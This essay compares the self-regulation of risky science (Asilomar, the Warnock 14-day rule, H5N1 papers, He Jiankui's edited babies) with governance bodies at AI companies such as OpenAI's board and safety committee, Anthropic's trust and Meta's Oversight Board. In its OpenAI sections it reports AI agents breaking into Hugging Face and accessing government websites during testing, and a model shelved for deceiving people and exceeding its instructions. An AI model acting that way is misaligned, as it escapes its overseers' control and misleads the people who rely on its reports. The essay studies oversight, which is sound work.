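Berg argues that Asilomar succeeded because scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Fredrickson says that a judgement of Asilomar must leave out both the absence of accidents and the benefits that followed. He is right, because the record would look much the same if the experiments had never been dangerous, as Watson believed. Berg acknowledges that scientists now overwhelmingly think the experiments were not dangerous.

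The decision looks good given what people knew in 1975. Suppose the rules delayed progress by two years, and the feared accident would have done as much harm as a 200-year delay. The rules were then worth having if they prevented an accident that had more than a 1% chance of happening, and nobody at the time could show that the chance was lower. The organisers also made the decision easy to correct, and the RAC eventually did so.

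Critics of the Asilomar conference object more to its agenda than to its rules. Before the last day, participants received an open letter from members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The signers, who included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the meeting's reputation has done lasting harm. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she suggests that it may have made scientists less able to take public concerns about new technologies seriously.

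Berg replied that weapons, gene therapy and modified crops were far in the future, and that the scientists expected society to deal with each as it came closer. This defence is fair for gene therapy but poor for weapons. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. However, a session on weapons would be very unlikely to have made them disclose the programme.

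Berg's defence is weakest on commerce. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that Berg knew about the application before the conference. Cobb says that Berg was horrified, and that the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked self-serving if the news had come out. Berg later wrote that the public trusted the scientists because they had acted against their own interests. He and the others who paused their work had done so, but the public trusted them without knowing about the application. Yi also notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules while racing to clone the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value.

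The public still had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a citizens' review board met twice a week in the autumn of 1976 and heard scientists argue over rival safety plans. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the board asked for a biohazards committee and regular inspections, which went beyond the federal rules, and that the city council passed them into law in February 1977. The strict local rules did not keep companies away, and Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry, though having Harvard and MIT nearby would probably have drawn companies there in any case.

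Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, thinks the discussion should always be wide and early, because "no one (or everyone) is an expert" on the future of a new technology. A meeting in February 2025 to mark Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary tried something like this, bringing together 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists and social scientists. They could not agree on a single position for any of their five themes, and published 27 separate statements, each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. The 1975 meeting reached a decision partly because it had one narrow question and its participants wanted to resume their work.

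Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar model would work for research on human embryos. The participants in 1975 disagreed about risks but shared an interest in continuing the research. People who think destroying an embryo is wrong have no such interest, and Berg thought only politics and majority rule could settle the matter.

### The Warnock Committee

The first baby conceived outside the body was born in England in 1978, and in 1982 the British government appointed a committee to advise on the new techniques. The moral philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Anne McLaren, the only embryologist, taught the others how embryos develop, much as Oppenheimer had taught physics to Lilienthal's consultants.

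In 1984 the committee recommended that scientists should need a licence to do research on human embryos and should not keep one alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a faint line that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about that time. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to regard as one individual, and it has no trace of a nervous system.

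The committee did not claim that these facts proved anything about an embryo's moral status. It accepted that development is continuous and that no single biological point marks when research becomes wrong, but it thought the public needed a precise limit. Warnock later remarked that everybody can count to 14. A rule against research on embryos that were "too developed" would have left each laboratory to decide what that meant.

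Members disagreed, and the report included their dissents, so Parliament could see what the arguments were. Three members opposed all research that would destroy embryos. Four more accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee approved creating them by only nine votes to seven. A larger or cleverer committee would not have removed this disagreement, because the members differed over how embryos should be treated, not how they develop.

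For six years the recommendation had no legal force. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have stopped embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing body, while scientists and patients' groups campaigned for the research. In April 1990 the Commons voted for embryo research by 364 to 193.

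The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appeared or after 14 days, whichever came first. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects laboratories. Doctors and embryo researchers could not chair the authority, and they had to make up fewer than half of its other members. These rules were a safeguard against capture, in which an overseer's decisions come to favour the interests of those it oversees.

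In 1979 an Ethics Advisory Board appointed by the American health department also proposed a 14-day limit. The department never adopted the proposal and let the board lapse in 1980. Federal rules required the board's approval before the government could pay for research on fertilisation outside the body, so its lapse blocked public funding for over a decade. Private clinics faced no national limit. The British committee gave similar advice and is famous largely because Parliament acted on it.

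### Extending the 14-day limit

For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge, England, and New York reached 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments to stay within the limit. Scientists then began to press for change. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past the limit from its list of forbidden research and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands proposed a limit of 28 days in 2023, and Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority did the same in late 2024, though only Parliament can change the limit in Britain.

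The best argument for extending the limit to 28 days is that many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, which scientists can hardly study in any other way because tissue from terminated pregnancies usually becomes available only later. The main argument against is that a limit does little to restrain research if it is extended as soon as it blocks something scientists want to do, and that they will ask for more time again. The biological case for stopping is also different at 28 days, since the heart starts to beat in the fourth week and the nervous system has begun to form.

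Warnock's reasoning allows for a different limit. If the aim was a clear rule that most people could accept, Parliament can choose another one, provided that people accept it. But scientists who want an extension cannot show that people would accept it by saying that it would be useful to them. The authority's support does not show this either, though the law at least prevents researchers from holding a majority there.

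Statutes can also become outdated. Scientists can now use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that resemble early embryos. These models probably fall outside the Act's definition of an embryo, so in 2024 British researchers wrote a voluntary code for them. Britain now relies on self-regulation for this newest part of the field, as it did in 1985.

### Bird flu and the American biosecurity board

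By 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The NIH had helped fund both projects. When the teams tried to publish, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board, set up in 2004, could only make recommendations.

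In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It thought the possible harm from misuse was too great. The journals held the papers back while the government looked for a way to give the details to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of experiment, which they later extended to a year. In February the World Health Organization convened 22 people, most of them flu specialists, who favoured eventually publishing the papers in full.

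The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish the Wisconsin paper and by 12 to 6 to publish the Dutch one. The majority now thought that the papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and that they could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The Dutch team had also made clear that ferrets which caught the virus through the air did not die of it. The minority still thought that the Dutch results could directly help someone who wanted to cause harm. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

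A good committee should change its recommendation when new evidence warrants it, and some of the evidence was new. But Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to the government that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted, and that the experts the board heard there had an interest in the research. NIH, which had funded the experiments, also ran the board. Walters had raised the same concern about the RAC, and saw good theoretical reasons for separating the oversight of research from its funding.

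Nobody could carry out the board's first recommendation, made in 2011. Officials found no workable way to share the details with some people and not others, partly because of laws on freedom of information and exports. By the following March, the board in effect had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful.

The Dutch government had more power than the board. Under a law meant to stop the spread of weapons, it required Ron Fouchier, the leader of the Dutch team, to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. By then, both laboratories already had the viruses. A board that first sees an experiment when the results are ready for publication can limit what others learn from it, but it is too late to prevent an accident.

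### American policy since 2012

American officials therefore began to review experiments earlier. In 2012 the government introduced rules for checking risky studies it funded. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a review of such proposals inside the health department. Very few projects went through this review, and critics complained that it was secret. In 2023 the biosecurity board recommended covering more viruses, and in May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to take effect a year later.

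On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until his officials had written a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal money for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but they missed the deadline and still had not issued it at the start of 2026.

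The power to withhold grants gave each of these policies some force, as it had for the RAC, but did not extend to research funded by others. Trump's order asked for a plan to cover that research too. Rules that depend on the president can also change quickly. British embryologists have worked under the same limit since 1990, while American virologists have faced a new policy every few years. Several of those changes followed accidents or elections, so they are not necessarily a sign of learning.

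### Edited babies

David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference in 1975, chaired another meeting on genetics in Washington in December 2015. By then a new tool called CRISPR had made it much easier to edit genes, including those of an embryo, whose descendants would inherit the changes. The national academies of the United States, Britain and China sponsored the meeting. Baltimore and the other organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing to make a baby until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus that doing so was appropriate.

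In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whom he had edited as embryos in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to keep a father with HIV from infecting his children, so the girls had little to gain. The announcement came just before a second international summit in Hong Kong, where Baltimore called the case a failure of self-regulation by scientists. A third edited child was born the next year.

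He Jiankui knew about the consensus on heritable editing when he edited the embryos. In 2017 a committee of the American academies had written that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions. He Jiankui cited this report in his defence, although his project met few of its conditions. Someone looking for permission could find it more easily in a list of conditions than in a plain prohibition.

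China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos, but they carried no clear penalties. Investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethical approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and implanting edited embryos became a crime in China in 2021. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning. Some urged him not to go ahead, but none raised the alarm publicly, and it was unclear whom they should have told.

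The consensus may still have influenced nearly everyone else. But the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If 1,000 people had the skill to edit an embryo, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of going ahead, the chance of at least one edited baby would be 63%. The harm in this case was confined to a few children, but a norm against making a dangerous virus would need to be far more reliable.

Cobb notes that the international summits have continued to oppose heritable editing, most recently in 2023, and that it is illegal in most countries. In the United States, Congress has blocked it since December 2015 by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials, a ban it must renew in each budget. Citizens' panels have discussed genome editing, but none has had the power to license or forbid it. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had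 raised about $30 million from investors to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Who decided or advised | Legal force | How easily outsiders could detect a breach | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly biologists, with more public members on the RAC from late 1978 | Conditions on federal grants, and some city laws | Fairly easily, while scientists wanted to publish | Low in 1974, high within a few years |
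| Embryo research | A mixed committee, then Parliament | Criminal law and licences | Fairly easily, since few laboratories had licences and inspectors visited them | Low for research near the limit |
| H5N1 | Scientists and security specialists | None at first, then conditions on grants | Easily for a published paper, but not for an experiment | Low, though careers were at stake |
| Genome editing | Scientists and ethicists from several countries | None for the 2015 statement, though national laws varied | With difficulty, since a clinic could keep an edited pregnancy secret | Moderate in 2018 and growing |

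Legal force seems to explain much of the difference. Embryo research has the strongest law and no known serious breach of the limit, while heritable editing had only a statement and guidelines when He Jiankui ignored them. But the British law was also the easiest to obey, because for 26 years nobody had the technical ability to break it, whereas He was able to do what the organisers had asked him not to do. The four cases differ in too many ways to separate the effect of the law from the effect of this technical barrier.

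The 1974 pause shows that scientists will sometimes comply with a request that has no legal force. They agreed to postpone a few experiments for some months, and their profession was small enough that a success would have been hard to hide. Within a few years commercial value weakened this restraint, as happened in the race to produce insulin. A company that can profit from a discovery without publishing it has less reason to reveal what it has done.

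A committee's membership seems to have mattered most in determining which questions it asked. The biologists at Asilomar wrote workable safety rules but left out patents and weapons, and the flu specialists in Geneva gave great weight to the value of flu research. Warnock's mixed committee spent much of its time on what ordinary people would tolerate, which helps to explain why its limit survived in Parliament. However, Warnock's committee also had two years, while the biosecurity board had only weeks to make its first decision.

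Famous committees are also a poor sample of committees in general. People remember Asilomar and Warnock because their advice took effect, and the 2015 summit because of the scandal that followed, but few remember the Ethics Advisory Board. Suppose that 20 committees out of 100 succeed, and that half of the successes but only 5% of the failures become famous. A historian who studies only the famous cases will then find ten successes and four failures, a success rate of 71%, when the true rate is 20%. The bias could also run the other way, since a committee that prevents a disaster may never be written about.

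## Boards, trusts and safety committees inside AI companies

Paul Berg and his fellow biologists paused their experiments in 1974 without having to ask shareholders, but the most capable AI models belong to companies that have raised enormous sums from investors. Some of these companies have given a board, a trust or a committee the legal power to restrain their own executives. OpenAI's directors used this power in November 2023, and most of them lost their seats within days.

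### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and created a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money. The charity's board controlled the commercial arm so that the directors could put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. Microsoft committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They gave no examples, and Microsoft heard about the decision only minutes before the public did. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter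 threatening to leave unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Altman was back four days after his dismissal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to the employees' revolt and pressure from investors. Of the directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and the investors could not vote to stop them. But an AI company depends on computers and on people who know how to improve its models, and Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and was willing to hire its staff. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with about 70 employees while the other 700 did much the same work at Microsoft, which had no duty to put humanity first. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission, but a collapse would have moved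 the technology elsewhere rather than ended its development.

The employees had a financial stake in the dispute, because the dismissal put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many of them sell shares. Their 700 signatures were also not independent, since people could see their colleagues signing and did not want to be left behind. But they had a reasonable complaint, because the directors had removed a popular leader without explaining why. The board might have kept enough support to survive if it had lined up a permanent successor and told the staff its reasons. The episode shows that staff and investors can defeat a board acting within its legal powers, but not that they always will.

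### Lost trust and safety

The law firm WilmerHale finished a review of Altman's dismissal in March 2024. It found that the directors dismissed him because trust between them had broken down, not because they were concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board had commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary. Altman rejoined the board when the summary came out.

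The review's finding contradicts the popular story that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model. But the board's trust in Altman is hard to separate from safety. Toner said on a podcast two months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied by pointing to the review. Toner and the review could both be right. Part-time directors can't test a model themselves, so they rely on what executives tell them. If they stop believing the chief executive, they can no longer judge whether the company's models are safe, even if no particular model worries them.

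### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee's first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own work. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. The committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model that OpenAI released that month. By February 2025 it also had the authority to delay a release until the company dealt with the committee's safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris.

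In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director of the company. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it signed a memorandum with California's. Stokel-Walker reports that under this agreement OpenAI's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Because the agreement is with a state attorney general, the committee's power has some backing from outside OpenAI.

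OpenAI's leadership, rather than the committee, makes the ordinary decisions about releases. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the committee oversees the result. Stokel-Walker says the final decision belongs to Altman or someone he designates. If the advisory group asked for two more months of testing and Altman refused, the release would go ahead unless the committee learned of the disagreement in time and stepped in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear which decisions reach either of them.

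Some dangers also arise before a committee can use its power over releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, when no release was imminent. The committee could have demanded stricter testing procedures beforehand, but only if its members had foreseen the problem or an employee had warned them. OpenAI has since said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers.

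The committee's information comes largely from OpenAI's staff, and outsiders cannot easily tell how well that works. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper was right, the committee lost an important source of specialist advice shortly before it had to oversee the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could make the committee less dependent on management's account.

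Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor who studies charities, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 agreement protects the charity's mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mostly giving out grants. But many directors sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards, and she said that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter, the committee's chairman, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces the problem in his case. The foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so its charitable budget depends on the success of the business it is supposed to restrain. Even a director who only wants the foundation to pay for medical research therefore has a reason to hope that the next model is safe enough to sell.

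State law provides another check. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement and a similar one in Europe. The California law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But each company writes its own framework, so the state mostly enforces promises the company chose to make.

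### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback there. He later advised the US government. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

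Christiano (2026) published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the day his appointment became widely known. He warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that the resulting systems could improve so quickly that people would permanently lose control of them. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he thinks this could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He did not believe the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

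These figures imply that Christiano expects the danger to grow, since 4% in the first year leaves about 6% for each of the next two. They are also far above most forecasters' estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The comparison is imperfect, because people could lose control of AI without dying out and AI has improved a great deal since 2022. Christiano calls his numbers subjective beliefs and does not claim to have derived them from a model. If another committee member thought the risk was a hundred times lower, the two would have to choose safeguards without agreeing about the danger.

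Christiano has only one vote on the committee, though he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took these issues. He also has influence beyond his vote. OpenAI appointed him knowing his views, and if he resigned in protest, reporters, regulators and employees would want to know why. The directors of 2023 had much stronger legal power, but they never clearly told the staff what was wrong.

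He also thinks that no company can bring the risk down to an acceptable level without coordinating with other companies and governments. He asked the world to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that also applies to his own committee.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and accurately telling users what it had done. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

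Jain also said that a model that stops at every obstacle is safer but less useful, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Someone had to decide how much disobedience to tolerate in return for a more persistent model.

OpenAI has not said who decided against release. Jain spoke for the company, and OpenAI's later account uses only "we". Given the company's rules, the Safety Advisory Group most likely recommended against release and Altman or his delegate agreed. The Safety and Security Committee could also have demanded that the company withhold the release, or executives could have acted first because they expected the committee to object. The public record is consistent with Altman making the decision or the committee overruling him. If Altman decided, the case shows that a chief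 executive can forgo a product launch for safety, but if the committee overruled him, it would be the first known time it had done so.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Days earlier it had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two American government agencies, and Altman had recently endorsed calls for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model that ignored its instructions would have been embarrassing that week. A company under less scrutiny might have treated the same test results differently, so the decision is only moderate evidence of how OpenAI will act without that scrutiny.

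### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, whose seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, tried to solve the problem by separating control of the board from ownership of the company. It is also a public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting such a purpose, so people harmed by a model could not enforce it in court.

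Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. The share of directors they choose was to grow over time and as the company raised more money. According to Stokel-Walker, after Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026, the trust could appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes would decide the other three.

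The trust has used its right to appoint directors, choosing the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 and later Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, warmly praised Narasimhan when the company announced his appointment, so the trust is unlikely to have forced him on the company. There is no public record of the trustees removing a director or choosing one against the founders' wishes.

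Anthropic describes the trust as a body of five people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. When it introduced the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic had picked the first five. In October 2026 there were four trustees, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026): Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

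None of these four has made a career in AI research. Their main task is to judge people, though their lack of technical background would be a serious weakness if they had to judge whether a model was safe. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions on thin evidence, and Stubbs has reviewed secret technical projects for the government. Christiano, an AI specialist, was one of the trust's first five members and left in 2024 to work for the American government. He has now helped to oversee both companies. That may be because few people combine his technical knowledge with a reputation for independence, or because the companies look for overseers among people they already know.

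The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's head of global affairs. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee. But a rule against owning shares does not remove the financial interest of a trustee who might later want a well-paid job at the company. A waiting period of a few years between the two roles would reduce this risk of capture, but it would also discourage some good candidates.

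### The founders' votes

Before the IPO, the seven founders created their own company, Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them control its votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agreed, they could cast about 61% of the votes, more than all other shareholders combined.

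The founders cannot vote out the trust's four directors. If the founders wanted to release a model that those four thought too dangerous, the four could outvote the other three directors, and could in principle replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. The four do not have to do what the trustees want, but the trustees can replace them. On paper this is a stronger defence against investors than most companies have.

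Anthropic's trust offers much less protection against what happened at OpenAI, where investors won without a single vote. Anthropic's seven founders have already left one AI company together, and many employees would probably follow them again. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff took only a weekend to arrange. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, they would need a successor the engineers respected and a reason the engineers accepted, however many board votes the directors had.

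Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus for investors that clearly required executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Christopher Liddell, a former White House official. A committee of two can meet quickly, and neither member can easily avoid responsibility by pointing to a majority. But if neither has the technical background to question a risk assessment, both will depend on the staff who wrote it.

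Some critics of these arrangements speak for investors, who will own much of a company whose direction they cannot change. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement that an independent committee nominate directors, and Anthropic has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on its nominating committee. Investors have a fairly weak complaint, since Anthropic told them before they bought shares that its decisions might hurt their returns, and anyone who dislikes those terms can invest elsewhere.

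People who own no shares have a stronger complaint, because they never agreed to the arrangement and cannot opt out of its consequences. Anthropic's filing says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Even if that is true, Estlund would ask what makes them boss. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the public had no part in choosing them. The trust at least gives some power to people other than the founders, but the trustees elect their own successors and can easily keep choosing people who think alike.

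Defenders can reply that the usual alternative is also worse for the public. Without the founders' majority, a fund that wanted faster growth could campaign to replace directors, and the trust's majority would be the only obstacle. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the seven founders with Elon Musk, who alone holds most of the power at SpaceX. Seven people who need a majority to act are less likely to follow one person's whim, but these seven have worked together for years and may share blind spots. Frazier called the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, and thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees might help preserve the mission.

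The founders' wealth is another reason to involve outsiders. A founder who owns about 3% of a company worth $1.5 trillion has a stake worth $45 billion, and would lose $450 million if a safety delay lowered the company's value by 1%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce the personal loss to about $90 million, but that is still a powerful reason to find the evidence for a delay unconvincing. Amodei's decision to delay training in November 2026 shows that a founder can act against this interest, but the trustees don't have this conflict because they own no shares.

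Once most of Anthropic's founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. Investors will then find it hard to replace many directors at once. This protects the company from a sudden takeover, but it would also make a complacent board harder to remove.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has given outsiders a narrower power and let them use it. Its Oversight Board began work in 2020. Users who think Meta wrongly removed a post or left one up can appeal to the board after exhausting Meta's own process, and Meta can also refer cases. Meta has promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's policy recommendations are only advisory.

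The board overturned Facebook's decisions in four of its first five cases, in January 2021. That May it ruled on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, a case the company had asked it to decide. It upheld the suspension but said Facebook could not make it indefinite, because the company's rules included no such penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook settled on a two-year suspension.

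A case from Cambodia shows why it matters whether a board gives orders or advice. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then the prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a video that Meta left on Facebook because it considered the speech newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, at little risk to itself, but refused to suspend the accounts, a step that might have got Facebook blocked throughout Cambodia.

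The Oversight Board's independence comes mainly from its finances. Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the members, and neither the trust nor Meta can dismiss them over their decisions. Still, Meta chose the first chairs, who helped it choose the other members, and the board will eventually need more money from Meta. Meta also decides how much the board can influence. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the board. The board complained that Meta had acted hastily but had no power to reverse the changes.

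Some of the board's members have offered it as a model for AI companies. The board does show that a company will accept orders from outsiders it pays, and that those outsiders will rule against it. But individual posts are unusually easy to oversee. Anyone can look at the post, a user with a grievance brings the case, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. Obeying the board rarely costs much money. With a new AI model, most of the evidence is secret, nobody outside may know there is a case to bring, and the company could lose billions by waiting. The board also usually rules weeks or months after a post appears. A body that ruled this late could review a company's decisions to ban chatbot users, but it could not stop a model from escaping during a test.

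In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board received about 400,000 appeals and issued about 50 decisions, or one for every 8,000 appeals. Such a low rate is tolerable when each decision sets an example for thousands of similar posts. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, so a committee could examine all of them. But it would have few past cases to learn from, and one bad mistake could outweigh all its successes.

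On 26 March 2019, Google announced a weaker kind of body, a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. As at OpenAI, employees decided the outcome although they had no formal vote. They could push a company towards caution or away from it, depending on what they cared about.

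### Powers that nobody has seen in use

| Body | Strongest formal power | Known use against management |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Dismissing the chief executive | Once, reversed within days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halting a release | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | None known |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Overturning decisions about posts | Often, and Meta usually complies |
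| Google's ethics council | Giving advice | None, because it never met |

The bodies with power over the most dangerous decisions have the thinnest records. This does not prove that they are weak, because executives who expect a committee to block a release may improve the model first or never propose releasing it.

The absence of reported overrides is still some evidence that a committee would never overrule management. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the committee is willing to do so. If a willing committee would overrule management on one release in ten, ten releases without an override lower that chance to about 26%. If outsiders hear about only half of all overrides, ten releases without a reported override lower it only to about 37%. The less a committee publishes, the less outsiders can learn from its apparent inaction, which benefits committees that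 never act.

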